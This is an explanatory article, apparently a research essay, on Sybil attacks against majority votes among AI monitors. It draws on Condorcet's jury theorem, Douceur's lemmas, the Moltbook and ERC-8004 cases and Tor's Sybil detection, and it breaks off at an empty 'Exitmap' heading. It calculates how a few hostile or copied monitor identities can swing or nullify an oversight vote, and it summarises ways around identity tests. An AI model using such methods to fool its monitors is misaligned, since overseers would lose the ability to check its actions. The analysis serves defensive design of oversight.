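# Sybil attacks on AI oversight: can a majority vote among apparently independent monitors be trusted?

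## What a majority vote among AI monitors assumes

An AI monitor is an AI system that judges the output or conduct of another AI system. Some developers use a panel of monitors and act on the majority's verdict, because a majority of judges who err independently is less likely to be wrong than a single judge. That reasoning fails if the judges are not separate. In a Sybil attack, one person or company joins a vote, a reputation system or a network under several names and gains the influence of several participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that in peer-to-peer networks, nobody can rule out such attacks under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities.

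Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers proposes to delete some old backups, and nine monitors vote on whether the deletion is safe. Seven vote "safe" and two vote "unsafe". Suppose also that each monitor is right 70% of the time, on safe and unsafe actions alike, and that before the vote the company thought the two answers equally likely. If the nine judge independently, the company should now be 98.6% sure that the deletion is safe. If five of the seven "safe" votes come from copies of one model that always vote alike, the same vote should make it only 70% sure. If those five monitors are instead controlled by someone who wants the backups deleted, and would have voted "safe" in any case, the company should be 50% sure, as it was before the vote.

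### Identity, instance, model and operator

"Nine monitors" can mean nine identities, instances, models or operators. The company sees *identities*, which are the names, accounts or keys under which verdicts arrive. The verdicts come from *instances*, which are individual running AI systems, each with its own prompt, tools and history. The term "instance" comes from *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues (2024), who wanted investigators to be able to identify the running system that had caused an incident. Each instance runs a *model*, the trained network that does the judging. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes the model from the software around it, which gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Two monitors are *copies* if they run the same model weights, whatever their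 prompts or names. The *operator* is the person or organisation that controls a monitor.

Knowing one of these does not establish the others. A request may include the name of the AI system that sent it, but Chan and colleagues point out that any attacker could mimic it. User accounts distinguish one user's systems from another's, but don't distinguish between several systems belonging to the same user. Network addresses may not reliably identify an instance either, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). A single instance can answer under nine names, and an operator can replace an old model with a new one overnight while keeping the same name.

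Operator and model vary separately, so a panel can have one or several of each.

In publicly described systems, one operator commonly uses the same model for an AI agent and its monitor. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, which monitors an AI agent that acts on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The critic checks each action the agent proposes against the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it. Google builds both the agent and the critic with its Gemini model. Debaters and judges can share a model too. In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a research system made of Gemini-based agents, one agent proposes hypotheses, another acts as a "virtual peer reviewer", and another ranks the hypotheses through pairwise comparisons and simulated debates.

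On a larger scale, the organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had one system review each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that every AI review was clearly labelled and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, so there was no AI vote to count. In all three cases, nobody could mistake the AI judges for a group of outsiders.

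One operator can also run several models. Microsoft's Model Council feature gives the same question to research agents built on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keeps both reports, and summarizes where they agree and differ. The models come from two companies, but both agents run inside Microsoft's product, so in a vote Microsoft is the operator of both.

The reverse case, several operators with one model, is harder to see from outside. Three banks might each rent the same model from the same vendor to screen payments. None of them is posing as anyone else, but all three verdicts come from one set of weights. Reid and colleagues warn that on the open internet no organisation can observe how far other people's agents rely on the same model as its own. Human panels can become less independent in a similar way. In a 2026 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, some reviewers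 may consult a language model through an interface that the organisers built into the reviewing site. The reviewers are still separate people, but some of the advice they get comes through the same channel.

GenLayer, a blockchain network, aims to have validators that run diverse AI models. They evaluate each transaction independently and accept it if a majority agrees. GenLayer's documentation justifies this design by Condorcet's jury theorem.

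### Condorcet's jury theorem and the nine votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies when a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions in modern form. The competence condition requires that every voter have the same probability of being right, and that this probability exceed one half. The independence condition requires that one voter's being right not change the probability that another is right. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

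This happens for the same reason that a slightly biased coin shows its bias after enough tosses. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the share of right votes in a large group settles close to *p*. Since *p* is above one half, the share is too.

If nine voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. This is the total probability that five or more of them are right. There are 126 ways to choose which five are right, so the probability of exactly five is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or 17.15%. The same calculation gives 26.68% for six, 26.68% for seven, 15.57% for eight and 4.04% for nine. The improvement over a single voter comes entirely from the voters making their mistakes on different occasions.

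If five of the nine monitors are identical copies that always vote alike, they form a majority by themselves and the other four never change a result. The panel is then right exactly when the copied model is right, which is 70% of the time. Real copies with different prompts, or with some randomness in their answers, will sometimes disagree, and the panel will then usually do somewhat better than 70%. If the five copies are hostile, their operator decides the outcome of every vote.

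Smaller blocks also make the majority less reliable. The table gives the probability that the majority is right when some of the nine monitors vote as a block and the rest are independent and 70% accurate. In the right-hand column, the block always votes for the wrong answer.

| Monitors in the block | Block is one honest model, right 70% of the time | Block is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.1% | 80.6% |
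| 2 | 87.4% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 0% |

An attacker does not need to control a majority of the panel. Three hostile identities out of nine make the panel worse than a coin toss, because five of the six honest monitors must then vote correctly for the majority to be right. Copies of an honest monitor do much less harm. Even five of them only reduce the panel's accuracy to that of a single monitor.

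The figures for the backup vote apply the same assumptions to one result instead of the long run. An independent "safe" vote from a monitor that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and an "unsafe" vote divides them by 7/3. Seven "safe" votes against two "unsafe" votes leave a net five for "safe", and 7/3 to the fifth power is about 69, so the odds of safety are about 69 to 1. If five of the "safe" votes are copies, they count as one vote, which makes the result three to two and the odds 7 to 3. If those five votes are instead hostile and would have been "safe" regardless, they carry no information, and the two honest "safe" votes cancel the two "unsafe" ones.

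Monitors' competence needs to be checked as carefully as their independence, because average accuracy can hide the kinds of cases they usually get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a judge who is right in most trials but may be wrong more often than not when witnesses lie and seem honest. Monitors face the same problem with actions designed to look harmless. If each of nine independent monitors is right only 40% of the time on such actions, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often. So a monitor's 70% accuracy on ordinary cases can't be assumed to hold for cases that an adversary has picked.

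### Two ways to lose independence

An operator can deliberately obtain several seats on the panel and use them together. Reid and colleagues write that an AI agent with spare identities could, for example, manufacture a consensus, manipulate a reputation score, or swamp any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. They also describe a variant in which the attacker takes control of existing agents instead of creating new identities.

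Using different models does not protect against this, because one person can still control all the answers. Someone who runs one monitor on GPT, one on Claude and one on Gemini can instruct all three to approve a particular action, or replace their verdicts before sending them.

The other way involves no bad intent. Honest models make the same mistakes without any contact with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why voters who cannot influence each other need not be independent in Condorcet's sense. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but shared causes can still affect both. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share concepts and habits of reasoning, and sit in the same hot room. One juror's error is some evidence that the testimony was misleading, which makes it more likely that the next juror got the case wrong too.

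AI monitors can also share causes of error. They may read the same transcript, follow the same instructions, or have learned from overlapping data. Different model names do not remove these causes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A designer can remove some shared causes and leave others. In Chrome, for instance, the critic that checks the agent sees only a description of the proposed action and none of the web page's unfiltered content, so text from a malicious page cannot reach it directly. This removes one source of shared error, but the critic and the agent both still derive from Gemini.

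Shared mistakes and a hidden common operator call for different evidence. To find shared mistakes, one can give the monitors questions with known answers and check whether they get the same ones wrong. That test is much weaker against a deliberate attacker, who can let every monitor they control answer honestly for months and then have them vote together on the one vote that matters. Detecting the attacker requires knowing who runs each monitor. But knowing that doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because models run by nine reputable companies could still have the same blind spot.

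In a debate, monitors read one another's arguments before they vote, so a hostile operator can persuade honest monitors as well as outvote them. Reid and colleagues cite research in which a single persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. The table above assumes that the honest monitors vote without hearing from the block, so it is too optimistic for debates.

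### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

The best-known figures on how easily one party can acquire many identities among AI agents come from Moltbook, a social network for agents that drew wide attention at the end of January 2026. Agents on the site post, comment, vote and build a reputation score. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

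Wiz found that Moltbook did not limit the rate of sign-ups, so a short program could have registered millions of agents. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. The open database held every agent's login credentials, so an attacker could have taken over existing accounts, including those with high reputations, instead of registering new ones. Moltbook's maintainer secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

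Reid and colleagues cite the case as "some evidence of identity fabrication", which slightly overstates what the numbers show. Moltbook accepted many agents per owner, so an owner could run a large fleet without deceiving anyone, and Wiz does not report that any owner used one to swing a vote. The average may also reflect a few owners with enormous fleets and thousands with a single agent. However, the 17,000 are accounts, and some people may have opened several, so the number of people could be lower still. The figures do show that a tally of agents on Moltbook could have counted one owner's view 88 times without anyone intending to cheat.

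Wiz could make the comparison because Moltbook kept a table of owners and had left it exposed. Profiles on the site publicly displayed Twitter handles, but Wiz learned from the database how few people owned the 1.5 million agents.

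## What Douceur proved about telling identities apart

Moltbook had a table of owners. Without one, an overseer who receives nine verdicts signed with nine keys must work out from the messages alone how many parties sent them. Douceur asked how far this is possible, and his answer explains why the first thing to establish about a panel is who, if anyone, vouches that its members are distinct.

### The model

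Douceur models a set of *entities* connected by a shared communication "cloud", which delivers whatever one entity sends to all the others within a bounded time. *Correct* entities follow whatever protocol the designer chooses, while *faulty* ones may do anything their resources allow. In an AI panel, an entity is most naturally understood as an operator together with all the hardware it controls.

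Every entity has enough computing power to use public-key cryptography and too little to break it. It can therefore create a pair of keys, use a hash of the public key as its name, and sign its messages. Nobody else can forge that name, so a signature shows that the same party has come back. But an entity can create as many key pairs as it likes, so two keys may belong to the same party. Signing also takes almost no computation. In a test described in *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), one laptop core signed in for 79,867 identities within two seconds.

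Douceur's model has no central authority. It also has no direct links between entities, because a cable to a particular machine would itself identify that machine. Otherwise, its conditions are easier than those of a real network, since messages always arrive and nobody can jam the channel. This makes the negative results stronger, because an overseer who fails under these conditions will not do better on the internet.

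Each correct entity presents one identity, and a faulty one may present several. A correct "local" entity (the overseer, in the case of a panel) decides which identities to accept. It can test them itself, or it can accept those that already accepted identities vouch for. Douceur proved two lemmas about each method.

### Testing identities directly

Without an authority, two identities can show they are separate only by doing something one entity could not do alone. So the overseer sets each identity a task that uses a large part of a limited resource. Douceur describes a task for each of three resources.

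To test communication, the overseer broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a set interval. To test storage, it sends each identity a large amount of unique, incompressible data, keeps a few excerpts, and later asks for them back. To test computation, it picks a large random number *y* and asks each identity to find an *x* and a *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in *n* zero bits. The identity can find them only by trial and error, so each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but the overseer can check an answer with a single hash.

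Lemma 1 limits how well any such test can work. If a faulty entity has ρ times the resources of the weakest entity the overseer is willing to admit, it can present ρ identities (rounded down). In the proof, the test must let ρ separate weak entities pass, or it would shut out honest members. The faulty entity has as many resources as those ρ entities combined, so it can do whatever they do. An operator with five times the minimum hardware can therefore present five identities, and a better test of the same resource won't prevent it.

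By Lemma 2, a single faulty entity can present any number of identities if the overseer tests them one after another. It can use its whole computer to pass as the first identity, then as the second, and so on. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the overseer can keep asking for new excerpts of the data each identity must store. An entity that deleted the first identity's data to make room for the second's will eventually fail. But these tests require honest members to give up most of their disk space for as long as they belong.

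### Letting accepted identities vouch for others

Testing everyone at once is hard in a large system, so a designer may want existing members to admit new ones. For example, the overseer could accept any newcomer that *q* accepted identities vouch for.

By Lemma 3, vouching fails once the faulty entities together hold *q* accepted identities, where *q* is the number of vouchers required, because those identities can vouch for any number of invented ones. A group of *F* faulty entities can reach *q* if *F* is at least *q*, or if their combined resources match those of *q* + *F* minimal entities. The extra *F* allows for rounding. An entity with 2.9 times the minimum resources gets only two identities, so each member of the group may waste almost a minimal entity's worth. If 20 vouchers are required, ten attackers with the combined resources of 30 minimal entities are certain to succeed, however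 they divide those resources.

Lemma 4 shows that even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities if the correct entities run their tests at different times. If the correct entities are split into groups of *q*, the attacker can pass the first group's tests under one name, then reuse the same resources to pass the second group's tests under another, and so on. Each name gets *q* vouchers, so the overseer accepts every name. With |*C*| correct entities, the attacker gets |*C*|/*q* identities, rounded down. With 1,000 correct entities and *q* = 10, one minimal machine gets 100 identities.

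To prevent this, all the correct entities must issue their challenges at the same time, and an honest newcomer must answer them all at once. With puzzles, the newcomer can do this by joining all the challengers' random numbers into one string and solving a single puzzle that contains every *y*, which is why the puzzle allows extra material both before and after *y*. An attacker could try the same trick to answer one challenger under several names, but the challenger would see that the joined strings were identical. Storage probably can't be shared this way, because a disk full of one challenger's data has no room for another's.

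Extra identities reduce the number of faulty operators that a vote can tolerate. Douceur's rule is that a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty operators when each of them presents *g* identities. If the system tolerates one third and each faulty operator presents five identities, the limit is one operator in fifteen. The rule is slightly too strict, because the extra identities also increase the total. If ten honest operators present one identity each and one faulty operator presents five, exactly a third of the 15 identities are faulty, so the true limit is one operator in eleven.

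Douceur concluded that a system without an authority could tell identities apart only under three conditions. All entities would need nearly identical resources. Every entity would have to validate all identities simultaneously. And each newcomer accepted on others' word would need more entities vouching for it than there are faulty entities. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large distributed system.

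### A computing test for nine monitors

Suppose outside operators supplied the nine monitors that voted on deleting the backups. At noon the company sends each monitor a fresh puzzle, due in ten seconds, which the slowest honest operator's computer can only just solve in time. Someone who controls five of the nine monitors needs five such computers, or one that is five times as fast, but they can rent that computing power and need it for only ten seconds.

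Budgets and hardware differ by far more than a factor of five. Maleki and colleagues estimate that one graphics card solves hash puzzles about 3,500 times as fast as an ordinary processor core, and that a machine built for mining Bitcoin is about 65 million times as fast. These ratios are the ρ of Lemma 1. If the company made the puzzle hard enough to take a graphics card ten seconds, an honest operator with one ordinary core would need almost ten hours.

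Solving such a puzzle also reveals little about who does the judging. Many operators rent a model from a vendor, so the verdict comes from the vendor's machines, but the operator can solve the puzzle on any server. The company could instead test the judging directly by sending each monitor a different long transcript and requiring all nine verdicts within a minute. This would catch someone running nine monitors on one slow computer, but not someone with nine accounts at a large vendor, which already serves many customers at once.

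Maleki and colleagues propose a puzzle that narrows the hardware gap. It uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra processors don't speed up a single answer. In every period, each identity must complete its own calculation, starting from a newly published random value and finishing by a shared deadline, which meets Douceur's requirement of simultaneous testing. The fastest known processor has an advantage of only about two to eight times over the ordinary machines in their comparison, and they estimate an advantage of about 28 times for a hypothetical specialised chip.

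The new scheme makes an attack much harder in a large network. Against 10,000 honest participants with one device each, an attacker with a single graphics card would hold 26% of the active identities under ordinary hash puzzles. Under the new scheme, an attacker whose processors are seven times as fast as the honest ones would need 100 cores to hold 6.5%, and 1,000 cores to hold 41%. Keeping a million identities active would take about 143,000 cores running at once.

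This does almost nothing for a panel of nine, because one core with the same sevenfold advantage can keep seven identities active, which is a majority.

### What the result does not rule out

Douceur's lemmas show that an overseer can't be sure of catching every Sybil attack, but they don't rule out catching some. An attacker with enough resources and care can pass as several parties, but many attackers are careless or have no reason to take care.

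ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries of AI agents, is an example. Anyone can register an agent and rate other people's. Owners may not rate their own agents, but the registry identifies them by blockchain address, so an owner can get round the rule with a second address. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

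Investigators flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum as Sybils, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, had no valid feedback left. So investigators can find many Sybils in a system without an identity authority, but they cannot certify that the remaining reviewers are separate people, and a careful attacker would be among those remaining. The Tor network also chose not to have an identity authority, and it depends on this kind of detection.

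### Authorities that nobody calls authorities

Some systems that appear to have no central authority depend on one they didn't set up. Douceur's examples include CFS, a cooperative storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so relied on ICANN, the organisation that oversees how addresses are allocated. Another system, EMBASSY, tied machines to cryptographic keys inside the hardware, and so relied on the company behind those devices. Douceur warned designers to keep track of such dependencies, because an apparently unrelated change can remove the protection. For example, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

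An implicit authority may also vouch for less than the overseer thinks. A phone company gives each customer a different number, but one number can often verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers that each supported five or more accounts. Suppose a number costs $1 and verifies five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents to set up. Five accounts then cost $1.50, while a defender who assumes one number per account would expect $5.50. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

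Device keys have a similar gap. Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, point out that only manual checks stop one person from acquiring several devices. They make the same criticism of official certificates. Douceur showed that a trusted authority can solve the problem, but did not say how the authority could ensure that each applicant gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, and find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

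For AI panels, it matters most who starts the monitors. A company that launches nine monitors on its own servers and gives each one a key is the identity authority. It knows that the nine have one operator, so Douceur's result is not a concern. The same is true of Google and the critic in Chrome. Such a company still has to worry about shared mistakes, because all nine monitors may be copies of the same model.

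An overseer that accepts outside monitors is in the position Douceur described unless someone it trusts has checked who runs them. Open registries and marketplaces where anybody can offer a monitor put an overseer in this position. Contracts with nine known firms are an intermediate case. The overseer then relies on company registers and its own knowledge of the firms, but two firms may have the same owner, or one may pass its work on to another. Where no trusted authority exists, credentials and attestation can supply one by providing signed evidence of who or what is behind a monitor.

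### Using distance to tell identities apart

Levine and colleagues sorted 90 papers that mentioned the Sybil attack. About half either recommended certification or offered no solution. Most of the others accepted a weaker goal than Douceur's or added an assumption that his 2002 model lacks.

*On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, by Bazzi and Konjevod, adds the assumption that every entity has a physical location. A machine can delay its replies and so appear farther away than it is, but it can't appear closer, because each message contains a random string that it must receive before it can reply. Reply times therefore put an upper limit on its distance.

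Suppose two honest machines, called beacons, are 6,000 km apart, and the only corrupt machine is 1,000 km from the first and therefore at least 5,000 km from the second. The corrupt machine can invent a million identities, but it cannot prove that any of them is within 3,000 km of the second beacon. If an overseer picks ten identities provably within 3,000 km of the first beacon and ten provably within 3,000 km of the second, at least one group of ten consists entirely of separate, honest machines, though the overseer may not know which.

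Bazzi and Konjevod call this a group-distinctness test. It gives a minimum number of separate entities in a group without determining whether any particular two are the same. Their example is storing copies of a file, where ten honest copies are enough whatever the other ten machines do. A majority vote is more demanding because the corrupt machine could hold all ten seats in its own region and tie the vote. The overseer would need more regions and have to count regions instead of identities.

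They also argue that Lemma 4 no longer holds once distance is taken into account. Beacons can help admit newcomers without all testing them at once, regardless of the newcomers' computing power. On a flat map, five beacons are enough to stop a single corrupt machine from posing as several in different places, even if one beacon is corrupt.

This result requires the corrupt machine to be inside the area that the beacons enclose, machines to stay put, and delays to behave at least approximately like distances. Corrupt machines that carry the beacons' own messages can distort the measurements, and Bazzi and Konjevod say they have no fully satisfactory solution to that. Colluding machines are also harder to contain. In one version, with three honest beacons that can limit how far their signals reach, *k* colluding machines can appear in up to *k*² places inside the triangle, so three machines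 could pass for nine.

Aspnes (2020) writes in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* that the idea never really caught on. Many users at one large institution look like a single machine, while an attacker who controls computers around the world looks like many machines.

Both problems are worse for AI monitors. Bazzi and Konjevod's method distinguishes machines in different places, but an overseer needs to distinguish operators. Nine honest operators may rent servers in the same data centre, and one dishonest operator can rent a server in each of nine cities. The reply time also locates only the machine that passes on the verdict, while the model may be running on another continent.

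### Counting trust or resources instead of identities

Other replies let an attacker create identities freely and try to limit what the identities can do. One approach relies on trust between members. SybilGuard, an early example, assumes that fake accounts can easily form links with one another but have few links to honest people, so the fakes form a group that is poorly connected to the rest of the network. Aspnes objects that an attacker with enough bogus social-network accounts would no longer stand out.

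*AgentValve* (2026) applies the trust-network idea to payments between AI agents. Honest agents set limits on how much they will risk on others, and a malicious agent can't raise those limits by inventing identities behind itself. The protection depends on honest agents choosing carefully whom to trust.

A reputation system's resistance to fake identities also depends on where trust starts. Some systems, such as Google's PageRank, score members using only the pattern of links between them. Levine and colleagues describe a proof by Cheng and Friedman that an attacker can copy this whole pattern with fake identities, and one of the fakes will then score at least as well as any original member. Systems in which trust spreads from a few chosen members resist this, but they put newcomers at a disadvantage, and whoever chooses the starting members acts as a small authority.

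Some systems give newcomers very little weight, but an attacker can overcome this by creating many identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, uses this kind of weighting and acknowledges the weakness. If a new identity has one hundredth of an established member's weight, 101 new identities outvote that member, and creating AI agents costs almost nothing. The proposal therefore calls for additional defences, including limits on how fast identities can appear and a registration fee for each operator.

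Bitcoin avoids counting identities. Its participants compete to solve puzzles, and their influence depends on their computing power, regardless of how many names they use. This works if honest participants control most of the computing power. Aspnes summarises a standard argument that the defence takes too many resources. Honest participants have to use about as much as an attacker would, every time, while an attacker can save up for one attempt. Bitcoin helps by paying people to take part, and Aspnes suspects that its unique size explains some of its survival. Later designs try to shift the burden. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020), for instance, looks for a scheme in which honest members use fewer resources than the attacker even when membership changes quickly.

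An overseer could weight monitors' votes by computing power or by a deposit of money. An operator would then gain nothing by splitting one budget among nine names. But the richest operator would have the most votes, and neither money nor hardware makes a monitor better at judging whether some backups are safe to delete. The overseer would still not know how many separate judgements it had received. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Bitcoin a single mining pool can be behind thousands of visible miners.

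## How Tor finds relays run by one operator

Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom on the internet. Volunteers run its *relays*, servers that pass on other people's encrypted traffic. Tor has about 9,500 relays, according to *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues, 2026). A user's software normally sends traffic through three of them in turn: a guard, a middle relay and an exit. The guard sees the user's address but not the destination, and the exit sees the destination but not the user's address. Someone who runs both can compare the timing of the traffic at each end and work out which site a particular user is visiting. An operator with many relays will be at both ends of some connections by chance, about one in a hundred if its relays carry a tenth of the guard traffic and a tenth of the exit traffic.

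Tor does not check who runs its relays. Douceur showed that ruling out Sybil attacks takes a central authority, but Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* that such an authority would conflict with Tor's aim of distributing trust. Letting anyone set up a relay quickly and anonymously has also helped the network grow, and identity checks would put off operators who value their privacy.

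The usual substitutes don't suit Tor either. Relay operators have no existing web of trust for a system like SybilGuard to use. Puzzles would add little, because each relay already takes bandwidth and computing power to run, and a well-funded attacker can pay for both. So Tor looks for relays that are configured or behave alike, and an overseer might do the same with AI monitors.

### Address limits and declared families

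Every hour, a small group of servers called *directory authorities* votes on a list of running relays, called the *consensus*. Users' software picks its relays from this list, which identifies each relay by its *fingerprint*, a hash of the relay's public key.

The authorities limit how many relays can share one internet address, and in 2023 Tor raised that limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues modelled an attacker who wants a quarter of the relays that help users find hidden services, which are servers whose location Tor conceals. The higher limit made this attack between 8% and 72% cheaper. The saving is largest where addresses are expensive compared with the other costs of running a relay.

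Under Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, users' software also must not choose two relays for the same path if they share a /16 network (a block of 65,536 neighbouring addresses) or belong to the same *family*, a set of relays that their operator has declared to be under common control. nusenu (2018) reported in *MyFamily and ContactInfo fields are required for operators running multiple tor instances* that Tor's manual began requiring anyone with several relays to declare them and give a working contact address in January 2018. Until then, the people who judged suspicious relays often could not ask the operator for an explanation.

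Under the original system, two relays were in the same family only if each listed the other. *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025) explains that accepting one-sided claims would have been dangerous because an attacker's relay could have listed every honest relay as family. A user's software that picked this relay would then have had to avoid all the honest ones and fill the other positions with the attacker's remaining relays.

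Mutual listing prevents that, but the total number of entries grows with the square of the family's size. Ten relays need 90 entries between them, and 100 relays need 9,900. By May 2025, family lists took up about 85% of the space in the relay descriptions that users' software downloads. The replacement is a certificate signed with the family's private key, so each relay needs only one entry.

The first stable version with family certificates came out in February 2026. In *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x*, Færøy (2026) had asked operators to adopt them but keep the old lists for a while, because older software can't read the certificates. Support for the previous version series ended on 1 June.

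A certificate stops outsiders from claiming to belong to a family, but an operator can still leave their own relay out of it. According to the Tor Project's design document, declaring a family remains voluntary, and people who hunt for bad relays can keep looking for undeclared families. *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti* (Perry, 2025) points out that the family and network rules constrain only honest relays. A malicious operator can omit the declaration and rent addresses in different blocks.

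Perry also argues that the rules do some harm. If a user's software never picks certain exits, a website the user visits repeatedly can infer which guard the user has, which makes the traffic easier to trace. Perry's proposal would relax the rules so that they only stop one family or network from supplying an entire path. The proposal was still under discussion in September 2026.

### Sybilhunter

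A malicious operator won't declare its relays as a family, so others have to infer which relays it runs. Winter and colleagues built a tool called sybilhunter that looks for signs of common control in Tor's public archives. They ran it on nine years of data, including 72,061 hourly consensuses from October 2007 to January 2016 and almost 35 million *descriptors*, the files in which relays report their own configuration. Running many servers is tedious, so operators tend to copy one configuration to all of them and to start, update and restart them together, which leaves patterns the tool can detect.

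**Churn.** The simplest method counts how many relays join or leave in an hour. If *C*ₜ is the set of relays in the consensus at hour *t*, and ∖ means "without", the two rates are:

joining: αₙ = |*C*ₜ ∖ *C*ₜ₋₁| / |*C*ₜ|

leaving: αₗ = |*C*ₜ₋₁ ∖ *C*ₜ| / |*C*ₜ₋₁|

The joining and leaving rates both run from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete turnover). Winter and colleagues adapted them from a formula that combined arrivals and departures, in which unusually few departures in an hour could hide a burst of arrivals. Suppose 300 new relays join a network of 6,700 within an hour, and nothing else changes. The joining rate is then 300/7,000, or 4.3%, compared with a median churn rate of about 2% in 2015. If the operator adds the same 300 relays at ten a day, they contribute about 0.006% an hour, and nobody will notice them in the total.

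A moving average over several hours helps reveal slower changes, and separate series for guards, exits and other types can reveal a surge in one of them. A person still has to look into every alarm. Winter and colleagues considered 181 alerts a year, or one every two days, tolerable. The biggest anomaly in the archive came from a change in the format of the consensus, not an attack. In August 2008, Tor stopped listing offline relays, and 822 relays disappeared at once.

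**Uptime.** Sybilhunter also compares when relays were online, because churn measures how many came or went but doesn't identify which belong together. It records each relay's history as a string of digits, one per hour, with 1 for online and 0 for offline. It then calculates the Pearson correlation *r* between two strings, which is 1 if the relays are always online at the same times and −1 if each is online exactly when the other is offline. The distance between them is 1 − *r*. For example, if one relay's record over ten hours is 1111001111 and another's is 1111001110, *r* is 0.76 and the distance is 0.24.

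The tool then sorts the relays by single-linkage clustering. It starts with every relay as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. This places relays with similar histories side by side in an image with one column per relay and one row per hour. The tool colours neighbouring columns red if their histories are identical.

Operators can't falsify this record just by editing a configuration file. Relays can misreport their operating system, Tor version and time since restart, but the authorities decide whether a relay is online by trying to connect to it. But the method can't compare relays that never go offline, because a string of ones has no variation to correlate.

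Relays run by separate operators can also go offline together for a shared reason. In April 2014, after researchers disclosed the Heartbleed bug in widely used encryption software, the authorities rejected about 1,700 relay fingerprints because the operators had not replaced their keys. The image for that month has a large red block of relays with identical histories. Tor has since caused more of these simultaneous departures by rejecting relays with outdated software about once a year. Dejaeghere and colleagues report that the largest round removed about 10% of the network.

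**Changes of fingerprint.** Sybilhunter lists every fingerprint it has seen at each internet address and ranks the addresses by how often their fingerprints have changed. This helps to find attackers who wanted particular identities rather than many at once. Some of them targeted hidden services. To reach a hidden service, a user must first look up its contact details, which were stored on six relays at the time of the study. The six changed daily, and Tor chose the relays whose fingerprints came closest to a value that anyone could calculate in advance. An attacker could generate keys until one had a suitable fingerprint, and so get their own relay chosen. Tor has since replaced this design.

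One relay had changed its fingerprint 936 times, but its nickname, "openwrt", suggested a home router that somebody restarted regularly. A suspicious block of addresses belonged to a virtual private network provider. Several of its customers ran relays, and their addresses kept changing. The method also found 88 addresses in Amazon's cloud that had used 1,424 fingerprints between them, all chosen systematically from narrow ranges. These addresses probably belonged to academics studying this attack.

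**Nearest neighbours.** If investigators already know one bad relay, they can search for others with a similar configuration. Sybilhunter joins each relay's nickname, address, port, bandwidth, exit policy (the destinations to which it will forward traffic) and other settings into one string. It then ranks all relays by the *Levenshtein distance* between their strings and the known relay's, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one string into the other. In a simplified example, "Bar10.0.0.2549001" is six edits from "Foo10.0.0.19001": three to change the name and three to turn 254 into 1. A search of 6,525 relays took about 1.5 seconds.

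Edit distance treats every character alike, although some similarities reveal much more than others. Two relays with the same unusual contact address are more likely to have one operator than two relays with the same popular version of Tor. *Protecting the Tor network from Sybil attacks*, a talk proposal by Winter, Ensafi and colleagues for an earlier version of this work, listed 13 separate comparisons, including contact details, address owner, software version and hours online. They found that using one distance for the whole string made searches much faster but let them use little of their knowledge about which similarities reveal most.

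### Exitmap

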